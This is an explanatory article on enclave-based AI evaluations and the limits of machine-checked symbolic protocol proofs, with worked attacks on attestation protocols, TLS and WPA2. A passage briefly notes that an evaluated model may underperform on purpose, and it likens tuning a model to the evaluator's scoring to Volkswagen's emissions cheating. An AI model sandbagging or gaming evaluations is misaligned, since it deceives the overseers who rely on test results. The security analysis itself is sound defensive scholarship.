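# What a symbolic protocol proof does and does not guarantee for enclave-based AI evaluation

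## What is an enclave-based evaluation, and where does a protocol proof enter?

An enclave-based evaluation tests an AI model inside an enclave, which is a program or virtual machine that the processor isolates from whoever operates the computer. Much of the literature calls an enclave a "trusted execution environment", or TEE. The model's developer loads the weights, an outside evaluator loads the test questions, and the enclave runs the test and releases the result. Neither side has to show the other what it loaded. AI companies, government institutes and nonprofits have run a few such evaluations since 2024.

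Before loading anything into the enclave, each side exchanges messages with it to check what it is running and to agree on encryption. These messages make up the protocol. Designers sometimes publish a machine-checked proof that their protocol is secure. How the parts of an evaluation fit together determines what such a proof can cover.

### Two secrets

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, put the cost of training a leading commercial model at tens of millions of dollars, which alone justifies guarding the weights. Developers and governments also worry about what a thief could do with them.

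The evaluator has three reasons to keep its tests and scoring private. If test questions get into training data, a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites Xu and colleagues (2024), who found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of the 31 models they tested. Some test sets, such as those about cyberattacks, are also dangerous in themselves. Finally, a developer who knows how the evaluator scores a model can tune the model to score well. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars detected the official emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel and kept their emissions low only during the test.

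They call this a mutual privacy problem, in which each party needs something the other wants to keep private. For a plain benchmark the need is indirect, since the evaluator can get a score without seeing the weights and the developer has no particular need to read the questions. But someone has to run the model on the questions, and whoever controls an ordinary computer can read both the weights and the questions on it.

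Usually, the evaluator sends questions to the developer's API and trusts the developer not to log them. Some developers offer "zero data retention", but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify it. For this reason, the makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark keep a separate "semi-private" set of problems for commercial APIs, and accept that this set might leak. Developers almost never hand over the weights instead. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe the same choice from the developer's side, at Google.

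A neutral third party could hold both secrets and run the test. Both sides would have to agree on someone and trust them completely, which Bucknall and colleagues expect to be politically hard. An enclave is an attempt to replace that third party with hardware.

### Enclave, measurement, attestation report, attested channel

On an ordinary cloud server, the operator can read the memory of any program. A processor with enclave support encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that no software can read. The chip creates this key when the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. Early designs such as Intel's SGX isolated a single program with little memory. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX isolate a whole virtual machine, and Nvidia's H100 extends the protection to the graphics processor, so a sizeable language model fits inside. According to Trask and colleagues, the cloud operator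 and the chip maker would have to collude to see what is inside the enclave. This assumes that the hardware works as its maker intended.

Isolation alone does not show an outsider which program is running in the enclave. The measurement does this. It is a hash of the code and configuration loaded into the enclave. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and in practice any change to the file changes it. Each layer of software, from the firmware up to the application, hashes the next before handing over control. A hash by itself is not very informative, so the software's publisher should also release the source code and a build procedure that produces the same file every time. Anyone can then rebuild the program and compare hashes. The lowest layers, the processor's own microcode and firmware, are closed, so the parties have to trust the vendor for those.

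Outsiders learn the measurement from an attestation report, which is a signed statement that an enclave with a given measurement supplied given data. The key that signs it, the attestation key, is rooted in the hardware, and the hardware vendor issues a certificate for it. The recipient of a report checks that the signature leads back to the vendor's certificate, that the measurement matches the expected one, and that the report contains the recipient's own nonce, a random number used only once. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) sets out these three checks for a related use. Without the nonce, somebody could replay an old report from an enclave that has since shut down. In the vocabulary of *RFC 9334* (RFC Editor), which describes a general architecture for attestation, the enclave is the "Attester", the report is "Evidence", a "Verifier"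 appraises it and a "Relying Party" acts on the outcome. The developer and the evaluator are both relying parties. Each can verify reports itself or use a verification service, which it then has to trust as well.

A valid report shows that a genuine enclave with the right code exists somewhere, but not that the connection over which the developer is about to send the weights ends in that enclave. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe this danger for TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*. An attacker who has obtained a service's credentials can accept the client's connection, read the request, pass it on to the real enclave and return the correct answer. The client sees a valid server identity, a valid attestation and a correct result, even though the attacker has read the secret data. To prevent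 this, the client needs an attested channel, an encrypted connection whose endpoint is the enclave described in the report.

Designs usually bind the attestation report to the channel through the report's data field. Before the chip signs the report, the enclave creates a key pair and puts the public key, or something else specific to the connection, into that field. The choice of what to bind affects security. *TEE Anchor* (2026) contrasts robust designs, which bind data such as the server's certificate, with weak ones, which bind only a nonce and so leave room for a relay attack. Researchers have found concrete attacks of this sort on several published designs.

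### The 2024 trial

In 2024, OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran the first small enclave evaluation between two organisations. It worked with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and from the AI company Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the set-up, which used an H100 enclave on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with AMD's SEV-SNP on the processor side. A researcher wrote the evaluation code against mock versions of the model and the data. Both organisations then reviewed and signed the code, and their servers sent the real model and data into the enclave over an encrypted channel. The researcher got the result, and the enclave shut down.

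The "real" assets were stand-ins. GPT-2, an old open model, replaced Anthropic's weights, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, replaced the institute's secret tests. The researcher could see the model's full architecture. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that Anthropic could see the evaluation code. OpenMined later conceded, in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, that the trial had missed the central milestone of protecting assets that were actually confidential. A pilot with one of Google's Gemini models reached that milestone in 2026.

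The trial measured the time needed to draft and approve the computation, which was 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Machine time accounted for only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Beers and Toner give a looser figure of under two hours for the run alone. The participants wrote that their pilot was about joint approval, not the attestation process. The pilot is therefore decent evidence that two organisations can agree on what an enclave should run, but it provides hardly any evidence on whether the messages between them and the enclave would withstand an attacker.

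### The example protocol

A simple protocol helps answer that question. The one below simplifies the audit protocol in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025). The developer D holds the weights W, and the evaluator E holds the tests T. Both have read the code that will run in the enclave, and both know its measurement m.

1. D and E each send the enclave a fresh nonce, $n_D$ and $n_E$.
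2. The enclave makes a key pair, keeps the private key in its memory, and returns an attestation report over its measurement, the public key and the nonces: $(m, pk, n_D, n_E)$.
3. D and E check the report. If it passes, D sends W and E sends T, each encrypted to $pk$.
4. The enclave decrypts both, runs the tests, and publishes the result R with a signature over $(R, h(W), h(T))$, where $h$ is a hash function.

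The signature in step 4 is a second attestation report, so it also contains m. Each side can recompute one of the two hashes and must get the other from its counterpart. The nonces appear only in the first report, so the final signature ties R to its inputs but not to a particular run. The enclave also doesn't learn who sent it W or T, so a stranger could send it their own tests, and E would notice only from the wrong hash at the end.

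The example simplifies the protocol of Schnabl and colleagues, which also has an optional stage in which the enclave compresses the model, a public log for the reports, and a later stage in which ordinary users check that they are talking to the audited model. In their protocol, the evaluator may also bring secret test code, which the enclave runs in a sandbox; in the example, m covers all code. The phrase "encrypted to $pk$" in step 3 stands for a two-part construction. The sender uses $pk$ to create a fresh symmetric key and a ciphertext from which only the holder of the private key can recover that key, then encrypts the bulky weights with the symmetric key.

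Besides shortening Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, the example adds nonces, because they state that their listing omits replay prevention. It also follows their prose rather than their pseudocode on the last step. In the prose, the final report binds the result R, while in the pseudocode it covers only the hashes of the model and the audit. If the report left R out, whoever passes the result along could replace a bad score with a good one and attach a valid report to it.

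The protocol has two goals. The first is secrecy, which means the attacker cannot derive W or T. The attacker includes anyone on the network and the operator of the host machine. It also includes E for the secrecy of W, and D for the secrecy of T. The second goal is agreement on R, which means that if D or E accepts R as the result of running T on W, then an enclave with measurement m computed R from that W and that T.

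### Five layers, and the one that a symbolic proof addresses

Whether a run of the protocol achieves these goals depends on five layers: the protocol design, the cryptographic primitives, the code, the hardware, and the evaluation itself. A symbolic proof addresses the protocol design.

A design flaw is a weakness in the protocol's messages. Suppose the report in step 2 covered only m and the nonces, with the public key sent alongside. The host's operator could then attach his own public key to the genuine report and forward both to D. All of D's checks would pass, and D would encrypt W to the operator's key. This attack requires no broken cipher, code bug or chip fault.

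Flaws like this are easy to overlook in longer protocols, and tools such as Tamarin and ProVerif search for them automatically. The designer writes the protocol as a set of rules and the goals as logical statements, and the tool looks for a sequence of messages that violates a goal. The search uses the symbolic model, which treats messages as formal terms and assumes cryptography is perfect. In a typical example, *PRA-TLS* (2026), a proposal for attested channels, uses Tamarin to verify four properties of the attestation evidence: freshness, to prevent replay; integrity, to prevent tampering; authenticity, to prevent forgery; and binding between a host's identity and its code, to prevent relay.

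The same models show where the proof leaves out the other layers. The PRA-TLS model uses Tamarin's built-in signatures and hashing, which are flawless by definition. If the real signature scheme allowed forgeries, an attacker could write a report for an enclave that does not exist, and the proof would not cover this attack.

With code, the gap is between the rules in the model and the program on the machine. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) models an enclave protocol in Tamarin and states that the integrity of the enclave's execution rests on Tamarin's assumption that every party faithfully follows its rules. A real program may not follow them. If the code in the example protocol writes W to an unencrypted log file, D will still find the measurement m it expected.

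The models also assume that the hardware works correctly. *Confidential Serverless Computing* (2025) presents a system called Hacher and verifies its attestation protocol in Tamarin for an unlimited number of machines and users. The model represents the making and checking of reports as black-box functions whose behavior is fixed by equations. A chip whose attestation key has leaked does not obey those equations, because anyone who holds the key can sign a report for any measurement.

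The evaluation itself lies outside the protocol. According to Bicakci, attestation can show which model processed which input, but it does not certify that the model made a good decision. In the example, W may differ from the weights that customers get, T may test the wrong thing, and the model may underperform on purpose. R can also reveal more than intended. If D and E approve code that prints every question next to the model's answer, the enclave will deliver T to D inside a correctly signed result.

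## What does a symbolic proof establish?

A symbolic proof shows that an attacker limited to a listed set of moves can never reach a specified bad outcome, however many times the honest parties run the protocol. Its value for the example protocol depends on which moves are listed, how the designer defines the outcome, and what the model assumes.

### Messages as terms, the attacker as a set of rules

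The model comes from Dolev and Yao's *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (1983). Public-key encryption worked well against someone who only taps the line, but a "saboteur" who impersonates users and alters messages could still break a badly designed protocol. In their first example, A sends B a secret M encrypted with B's public key, and B acknowledges by returning M encrypted with the public key of the sender named in the message. The saboteur Z intercepts A's message, replaces A's name with his own, and sends it on. B then returns M encrypted with Z's key, so Z can read it.

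Putting the sender's name inside the encryption fixes this. But when Dolev and Yao added another layer of encryption around M, the fixed protocol became breakable again, through a seven-step attack in which Z starts two conversations of his own. They wanted a mathematical model because informal arguments are unreliable here.

In the model, a message is a term, which is an expression built from names and function symbols. A name stands for a basic value such as a key, a nonce or the weights W. Equations state how the functions interact:

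$$\mathsf{dec}(\mathsf{enc}(x,k),k)=x$$
$$\mathsf{adec}(\mathsf{aenc}(x,\mathsf{pk}(s)),s)=x$$
$$\mathsf{check}(\mathsf{sign}(x,a),\mathsf{pk}(a))=x$$

The first line covers shared-key encryption, the second public-key encryption, and the third signatures. Two terms are equal only if the equations make them equal. Someone who holds $\mathsf{enc}(x,k)$ without $k$ therefore learns nothing about $x$, not even its length. In Dolev and Yao's original version, the equations only let operations cancel out. Encryption cancels decryption with the same user's keys, and removing a name from a message cancels attaching it. A protocol was insecure if the saboteur could make everything around M cancel. Modern tools accept richer equations. Cheval, one of the developers of the ProVerif tool, cites Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which needs $\mathsf{exp}(\mathsf{exp}(g,x),y)=\mathsf{exp}(\mathsf{exp}(g,y),x)$.

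The symbolic model represents random values as fresh names, each different from every other. The attacker can create new names but can never guess anyone else's, so the model leaves out the tiny chance of guessing a key in reality.

The attacker knows a set of terms. Every message passes through him, so he adds it to his set, and he can withhold it or replace it with any other term he knows. He derives new terms by applying rules. Winskel (2020), in *Topics in Concurrency*, writes these rules as four small programs, which pair two known messages, split a pair, encrypt with anyone's public key, and decrypt with a private key the attacker holds. Hashing and signing need one more rule each. The attacker is also a legitimate user of the network, so honest parties may choose to talk to him.

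*The Logic of Authentication Protocols* describes this adversary as much stronger than those usually assumed in distributed computing research, because every message must go through him. But he only controls the network and cannot break encryption, which the model treats as a black box. Some refined models let him exploit certain weaknesses of real cryptographic primitives.

### Secrecy and agreement as formulas

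A trace is the list of events in one possible execution, which may contain any number of interleaved sessions. A property is a formula that has to be true of every trace. For the secrecy of the weights, the designer has the developer's role record an event $\mathsf{Secret}(W)$, and writes $\mathsf{K}(W)$ for the event that the attacker knows W:

$$\forall W,i.\ \ \mathsf{Secret}(W)@i \Rightarrow \neg\exists j.\ \mathsf{K}(W)@j$$

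In words, if D marks W as secret at any time $i$, there is no time $j$ at which the attacker knows it.

Agreement needs two events. D or E records $\mathsf{Accept}$ on accepting a result, and the enclave records $\mathsf{Computed}$ on producing one. With $w$ and $t$ for the hashes of W and T, agreement on R is:

$$\forall m,R,w,t,i.\ \ \mathsf{Accept}(m,R,w,t)@i \Rightarrow \exists j.\ \mathsf{Computed}(m,R,w,t)@j$$

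Wilson, Asplund and Johansson prove in *Extending the Authentication Hierarchy with One-Way Agreement* that requiring the computation to come before the acceptance would not strengthen the formula. If the acceptance came first in some trace, the attacker could stop all traffic right after it. The shortened trace would then contain an acceptance without a computation, which already violates the formula.

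*A Hierarchy of Authentication Specification* (Lowe, 1997) ranks several levels of agreement by strength. The stronger levels require both parties to know whom they are dealing with, which does not suit attestation because the enclave usually does not know who is asking. Wilson and colleagues therefore added one-way versions and matched them to attacks on attestation. The levels apply to the example protocol as follows.

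| Property | What must be true when D accepts R | Attack it excludes | Example protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliveness | An enclave with measurement m has run at some time | Another device answers in its place | Holds |
| One-way non-injective agreement | Such an enclave computed this R from these inputs | Someone alters the result | Holds |
| One-way injective agreement | In addition, each acceptance has a computation of its own | Someone replays an old result | Fails |
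| Lowe's injective agreement | In addition, the enclave took D to be its partner | Someone else poses as the initiator | Fails |

If D and E repeat an evaluation with the same W and T, the attacker can give them the R from an earlier run, because the final signature contains no nonces. Signing the two nonces along with R would prevent this. The failure in the last row is less worrying for the result itself. Wilson and colleagues see no security benefit in naming the verifier when nothing follows the attestation, but here the secret uploads follow it, and the enclave cannot tell who sent them.

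Some goals do not fit either formula. Suppose everyone knows two benchmarks, and E wants to hide which of them it used. A proof that T is secret would not help E, because the attacker already knows both benchmarks. E needs the attacker to be unable to tell a run with one benchmark from a run with the other. This is an equivalence property, which compares two systems instead of examining one trace at a time. The example protocol fails it, since the enclave publishes $h(T)$ and the attacker can hash both benchmarks to see which one matches.

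### The attack when the report leaves out the key

Let $a$ be the attestation key, $s$ the private key that the enclave creates, and $z$ a private key that belongs to the attacker, who in this case operates the host. Everyone knows m and $\mathsf{pk}(a)$. In the flawed design mentioned earlier, the report covers only the measurement and the nonces:

$$\rho=\mathsf{sign}((m,n_D,n_E),a)$$

The attacker can then derive W in five steps.

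1. D sends $n_D$ and E sends $n_E$. The attacker notes both and delivers them to the enclave.
2. The enclave creates $s$ and sends $\rho$, with $\mathsf{pk}(s)$ alongside. The attacker keeps $\rho$ and withholds $\mathsf{pk}(s)$.
3. The attacker delivers $\rho$ and $\mathsf{pk}(z)$ to D.
4. D computes $\mathsf{check}(\rho,\mathsf{pk}(a))=(m,n_D,n_E)$, finds the right measurement and its own nonce, and sends $\mathsf{aenc}(W,\mathsf{pk}(z))$.
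5. The attacker computes $\mathsf{adec}(\mathsf{aenc}(W,\mathsf{pk}(z)),z)=W$.

The trace now contains both $\mathsf{Secret}(W)$ and $\mathsf{K}(W)$, so the secrecy formula is false. The same substitution gets him T from E.

He can also hide the attack by encrypting W to $\mathsf{pk}(s)$ and passing the ciphertext to the real enclave. The evaluation then runs normally and R is correct. Agreement on R therefore still holds, and a designer who used a tool to check only agreement would get a valid proof for a protocol that gives the weights to the host's operator.

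### Why the derivation fails when the report contains the key

Restoring the key makes the signed data $(m,\mathsf{pk}(s),n_D,n_E)$, which closes this hole but opens a smaller one. The final report is a signature over $(m,R,h(W),h(T))$, which has the same shape, and the enclave accepts nonces from anybody. After one honest run the two hashes are public. The attacker can start a new enclave with the same code and send it $h(W)$ and $h(T)$ as "nonces". The enclave returns a genuine report that looks exactly like a final result whose score is a public key. A real program might reject a public key as a malformed score, or it might not, but in the model D accepts it and agreement fails. The usual remedy is a label at the front of the signed data:

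$$\rho=\mathsf{sign}((\text{key},m,\mathsf{pk}(s),n_D,n_E),a)$$

Final reports start with "result" instead. This is also roughly how the tools help in practice, since a repair can break something else and the designer has to rerun the analysis.

Now the attacker returns to step 3. He needs a report that contains $\mathsf{pk}(z)$, but he cannot sign one because he lacks $a$. An enclave running his own code could put $\mathsf{pk}(z)$ into a report, but D would reject it because it would carry a different measurement. An enclave with measurement m reports only a key whose private half it has just created.

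This defeats one attack, but a proof has to defeat every attack, in any number of sessions. The standard way is to examine the attacker's first success. Suppose that in some trace the attacker learns the attestation key $a$, the private key $s$ of some enclave with measurement m, or the weights W, and consider the earliest moment at which he learns any of these.

- It cannot be $a$, which the hardware uses only to sign. No equation extracts a key from a signature.
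- It cannot be $s$, which leaves the enclave only inside $\mathsf{pk}(s)$. No equation turns a public key into its private key.
- It cannot be W. W leaves D only as $\mathsf{aenc}(W,x)$, where $x$ is the key in a valid report with measurement m. The attacker did not have $a$ at that point, so the hardware signed the report for an enclave with measurement m, and $x$ is $\mathsf{pk}(s)$ for some $s$ that he does not know either. W leaves the enclave only inside $h(W)$ and inside the result $R=\mathsf{eval}(W,T)$, and no equation undoes these functions.

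So there is no earliest moment, and the attacker never learns any of the three. The argument holds for any number of sessions, because further sessions add only fresh names and messages of the same few shapes, which the same cases cover. A finite proof can therefore cover an infinite number of runs.

The argument also does not use the nonces. If an attacker replays an old report, D encrypts W to an enclave that has shut down, which wastes D's time but does not reveal W. Nonces matter for the secrecy of W only in a model where an enclave's private key can leak after the enclave has finished.

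### The assumptions

Each step of the form "the attacker cannot" used an assumption. The complete list is:

1. **Unforgeable reports.** Nobody can produce a valid report without the attestation key, and the hardware signs only the true measurement of an enclave together with data from that same enclave.
2. **A secret attestation key.** The key $a$ never leaves the hardware.
3. **Private enclave memory.** Nobody outside the enclave can read or change $s$, W or T inside it.
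4. **Code that behaves as measured.** The program with measurement m carries out exactly the steps in the model and sends nothing else.
5. **An evaluation that reveals nothing else.** R does not help anyone derive W or T.
6. **Perfect primitives.** Encryption, signatures and hashes have no properties beyond the equations, and nobody can guess a random value.
7. **Correct endpoints.** D and E know the right m and the vendor's real public key, carry out every check, and do not leak their own secrets.

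Assumption 5 is stronger than it seems. The enclave does not authenticate senders, so an attacker can run D's weights on tests of his own choosing, or run E's tests on a model he built to repeat its input. He can even resubmit D's ciphertext as if it contained tests. The function $\mathsf{eval}$ has to be safe in all these cases. In the symbolic model, it is safe only because the designer wrote no equation for it. Safety is harder to ensure in the fuller protocol of Schnabl and colleagues, where the upload includes secret test code. The published listing has no step that checks who uploaded this code, so a stranger could upload his own and try to write the weights into R.

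Careful authors put some of the assumptions into the property itself. Sardar (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS Protocols*, states goals in the form "holds unless". The integrity of attestation evidence, for example, should hold unless the attestation key leaks or the hash function is weak. For the example protocol, the designer would add a rule that gives $a$ to the attacker and records the event $\mathsf{Leak}(a)$, and would then prove:

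$$\mathsf{Secret}(W)@i \wedge \mathsf{K}(W)@j \Rightarrow \exists k.\ \mathsf{Leak}(a)@k \wedge k<j$$

This is more informative than plain secrecy under assumption 2, because it shows that within the model a leaked attestation key is the only way to lose W. Sardar lists other things the model leaves out, including an attack that changes the system between its measurement and its use. In *Oblivious Digital Tokens*, Liskij, Ding and colleagues (2025) use Tamarin to prove a property for devices that carry a digital red cross emblem. They explicitly assume that no attacker on this property can break the enclave, and they warn that someone who stole an enclave key could defeat the property directly by cloning the emblem.

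### How ProVerif and Tamarin reach a verdict

Dolev and Yao gave efficient algorithms for checking the security of a narrow class of protocols, those that only encrypt, decrypt and attach names. Dolev later published a faster algorithm with Even and Karp for "ping-pong" protocols, in which each party applies a fixed sequence of operations to the last message and sends it back.

The general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every protocol. The reason is that a protocol can simulate a computer program. Suppose a participant with a secret key $k$ accepts an encrypted snapshot of a running program, decrypts it, advances the program by one step, and returns the new snapshot encrypted under $k$. If the program has finished, the participant publishes a secret instead. The attacker cannot forge snapshots, so he can only feed each one back in, and he learns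 the secret if and only if the program halts. An algorithm that decided secrecy for all protocols would then decide whether any given program halts, and Turing proved that no algorithm can. The construction needs unlimited sessions and messages of unlimited size, and the tools allow both.

ProVerif and Tamarin deal with this differently. ProVerif simplifies the problem. As Blanchet (2011), in *Automatic Verification of Cryptographic Protocols in the Formal Model*, outlines, it translates the protocol into logical clauses about what the attacker can know, and turns the property into a question about what follows from them. Part of the developer's role in the flawed example becomes this clause:

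$$\mathsf{att}(\mathsf{sign}((m,n_D,n_E),a)) \wedge \mathsf{att}(x) \Rightarrow \mathsf{att}(\mathsf{aenc}(W,x))$$

If the attacker has the report and any key $x$, he can get W encrypted to $x$. If he chooses $x=\mathsf{pk}(z)$, he can decrypt the result and obtain W. In the repaired protocol, the signature includes $x$, and the only clause that yields such a signature with measurement m has $\mathsf{pk}(s)$ in place of $x$. ProVerif combines clauses until it can derive nothing new, and $\mathsf{att}(W)$ is not among the results.

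The simplification is that the attacker can use a clause any number of times. An enclave that handles one upload and then shuts down may, in the clauses, handle several. So ProVerif covers every real behavior and some impossible ones. OCaml's *proverif Documentation* puts the consequence plainly: the tool may report false attacks, but if it claims that a property holds, the property does hold. (That is, it holds of the model, provided that ProVerif itself has no bugs.) According to Blanchet, Smyth and colleagues (2023), in *ProVerif 2.05*, when a proof fails the tool tries to reconstruct an actual trace that violates the property. This leads to three answers:

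- "True" means that the property holds in every trace of the model, for any number of sessions.
- "False" means that ProVerif has found a trace that violates the property.
- "Cannot be proved" means that the clauses permit an attack but ProVerif could not turn it into a trace. The protocol may be secure or insecure.

ProVerif may also run forever.

Tamarin does not simplify in this way. In *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface*, Paradžik, Derek and Horvat (2024) used it to model the commands and messages of AMD's SEV-SNP. In Tamarin, a protocol is a set of rules that consume and produce facts. One of their rules consumes the fact that a virtual machine is running, takes in some data, sends an encrypted request for an attestation report, and produces the fact that the machine is waiting. Because the rule consumes the first fact, the machine cannot be running and waiting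 at once. They chose Tamarin partly for this handling of state, since the host can suspend a machine and resume it later.

To prove a property, Tamarin negates it and searches for a trace that satisfies the negation. If it finds one, the trace is an attack. If every branch of the search ends in a contradiction, the tree of branches is the proof. Tamarin never returns "cannot be proved", but the search may not end, in which case the user has to guide it or supply intermediate lemmas. Paradžik and colleagues wrote scripts and lemmas for this purpose and analyzed nearly a hundred properties. They proved the critical secrecy properties and found several attacks, including one on the integrity of attestation reports, which bears on assumption 1. Like a proof, an attack found this way is a result about the model. Paradžik and colleagues believe that the attacks fit both AMD's specification and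 its firmware, but they did not try them on real hardware.

### Proofs that are true of nothing

The agreement formula has the form "if D accepts, then the enclave computed", so it is true if D never accepts. A model with a mistake that stops every run before D accepts will therefore pass this check.

The listings that Schnabl and colleagues published contain an example of an error that a proof of agreement would not reveal, almost certainly a misprint. D and E each send the enclave a small ciphertext that contains the key to their upload. In the audit listing, the enclave tries to recover E's key by opening D's ciphertext a second time. In a model that copied this line, the enclave would have the wrong key and could not decrypt E's tests, so no honest run would ever produce a result. A tool would still report agreement on R as "true". The listing for the optional preparation stage has another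 apparent misprint, about equally small, where the enclave encrypts the compressed model with the key's ciphertext instead of the key. That ciphertext has already crossed the network, so a tool would immediately report that the attacker can read the model.

The basic test for this problem is to use the tool to check whether each important event can happen at all. In Tamarin, the user writes a lemma that some trace exists in which D and E both accept a result with no interference from the attacker. In ProVerif, the user asks it to prove that the event never happens, and the answer should be "false". Restrictions, the conditions a modeler uses to make Tamarin ignore certain traces, also need checking, because a badly written one can exclude attacks as well as meaningless traces.

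A second test is to break the model on purpose. Paradžik and colleagues kept variants of their model that deliberately depart from AMD's specification, to confirm that Tamarin finds the expected attacks. For the example protocol, one would delete $\mathsf{pk}(s)$ from the report and check that Tamarin returns the five-step attack. If it still reports "true", something in the model is wrong. A published proof is much easier to believe if it includes these checks.

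### What the method has found

The best-known success concerns a protocol that Needham and Schroeder published in 1978. A and B want to confirm each other's identity using public keys. A sends B a nonce and A's name, encrypted to B. B returns that nonce with one of its own, encrypted to A. A then sends B's nonce back, encrypted to B. Only B could have read the first message and only A the second, so the protocol looks sound, and it had passed an analysis in BAN logic, a well-known formal method of the 1980s.

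Lowe found an attack in 1995. It begins when A starts an ordinary conversation with an attacker, I.

1. A sends I the nonce $n_A$ and the name A, encrypted to I.
2. I decrypts the message and encrypts the contents to B. B thinks that A wants to talk.
3. B sends $(n_A,n_B)$ encrypted to A. I cannot read this message but forwards it.
4. A sees $n_A$, assumes that the reply comes from I, and sends $n_B$ encrypted to I.
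5. I decrypts $n_B$ and sends it to B, encrypted to B.

B now believes that it is talking to A, which has never contacted B. In terms of events, B accepts A as its partner, but A has no matching event. The attacker must be a legitimate user, as Dolev and Yao had assumed, so an analyst who considers only outsiders will miss the attack. Lowe's repair adds B's name to the reply, and A stops because it expects I's name there. ProVerif's manual uses the protocol as its case study.

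The second case is draft 10 of TLS 1.3, which Cremers, Horvat and colleagues (2016) modeled in Tamarin. The draft's handshake met its main goals. They then added a planned feature to the model, which let a server ask a client to prove its identity after the connection was running. Tamarin found an attack that combined this feature with session resumption, where a client and a server reconnect using a key they stored earlier.

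In the attack, Alice connects to a server that Mallory runs, and Mallory connects to Bob's server. The two connections have different stored keys, but Mallory gives both keys the same identifier. When Alice reconnects, Mallory copies the random values from each connection into the other, so the two handshakes look identical. Bob's server then asks the client to prove its identity. Mallory passes the request to Alice, who signs a hash of her own handshake, and Mallory passes the signature to Bob. The signature is also valid for Bob's handshake, so Bob takes Mallory for Alice. The TLS working group confirmed the problem while the standard was still a draft. One remedy is to make the signature also cover a value that depends on the stored key.

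Both flaws resemble the one in the example protocol. A genuine message omits which party or key it is for, and the attacker uses it somewhere else. Sardar has found the same kind of omission in published designs for attested TLS. People overlook these omissions because each message looks fine on its own, whereas a tool tries all the combinations of messages.

The TLS analysis also shows that what a proof guarantees depends on the exact formula proved. Wilson and colleagues point out that Cremers and colleagues proved one-way non-injective agreement for server authentication. This property guarantees that client and server agree on the data but does not exclude replay. Wilson and colleagues say that formally ruling out replay attacks would have required a stronger property, but they do not claim that such attacks on TLS exist.

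## What if the proof states the wrong property or too weak an attacker?

A protocol with a correct proof can still be broken by an attack that the symbolic model can express. The attack may violate a property that nobody wrote down, or use an ability that the designer did not give the modeled attacker. One well-known example is in Wi-Fi security, and since 2025 researchers have found others in attested channels, which enclave evaluations depend on.

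### A key installed twice

The WPA2 protocol secured most Wi-Fi networks from the mid-2000s on. *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) proved that its four-way handshake keeps the session key secret and authenticates both sides. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) later showed how to break WPA2 through the same handshake without contradicting the proof.

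The client and the access point start with a shared long-term key, which on a home network comes from the password.

1. The access point sends a nonce.
2. The client replies with a nonce of its own. Both can now compute a fresh session key.
3. The access point tells the client to install the key, which means to start encrypting with it.
4. The client confirms and installs the key.

Radio links lose messages, so an access point that does not receive message 4 sends message 3 again. Clients then installed the same key a second time, which reset their packet counter. WPA2 encrypts each packet by combining it with a keystream computed from the key and the counter. After a reset, the client encrypts new packets with keystreams it has already used. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are two packets with the same keystream $r$, then

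$$c_1\oplus c_2=(p_1\oplus r)\oplus(p_2\oplus r)=p_1\oplus p_2$$

An attacker who blocks message 4 can cause this deliberately, and if he can guess $p_1$ he also gets $p_2$.

The attacker never learns the session key and never poses as either party, so the properties proved in 2005 remain true. The proof had no event for installing a key, and therefore no property about installing it only once. Cryptographers had separately proved that the encryption is secure as long as no counter value repeats under the same key, but nobody had proved that the handshake prevents such repeats.

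*A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) presents the first model detailed enough to detect the attack. The model, built in Tamarin, includes retransmitted messages, key installation, packet counters, and the consequences of repeating a counter value, all of which the older work had left out. It also covers how the handshake interacts with other parts of WPA2, such as its sleep mode. The model is still symbolic, and the paper uses it to show that the patched protocol meets its goals.

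### Diversion: the right code on an unknown machine

Attested TLS adds an attestation report to a TLS connection. In the usual TLS 1.3 handshake, the client sends a message called ClientHello with a random value and $g^x$. The server answers with $g^y$, and both compute the shared secret $g^{xy}$, which an eavesdropper cannot compute. They derive handshake keys from it to encrypt the rest of the handshake. The server then sends a certificate that ties a public key to the server's name, signs the handshake with the matching private key, and sends a closing message called Finished. Both sides then derive the application keys, which protect the application data.

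*Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026) sorts designs by whether the server produces its attestation report before, during or after the TLS handshake. Attestation during the handshake ("intra-handshake" or "early" attestation) requires invasive changes to TLS, while attestation afterwards requires no changes to it.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyzes Intel's RA-TLS, which attests before the handshake, and TLS-a, which attests during it. TLS-a is a draft submitted to the IETF, which standardizes internet protocols. In both designs, the server sends its attestation report in place of its certificate and signs the handshake with a temporary key named in the report.

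Only the certificate contained the server's identity. Without the certificate, the client learns that some enclave runs the right code, but not whose machine it is on. An attacker who controls the network can divert the connection to any other enclave with the same code, and all the client's checks will pass. Sardar described this to the IETF's TLS group in February 2025, using the example of a customer who wants to reach Deutsche Bank and learns only that the platform at the other end is as expected.

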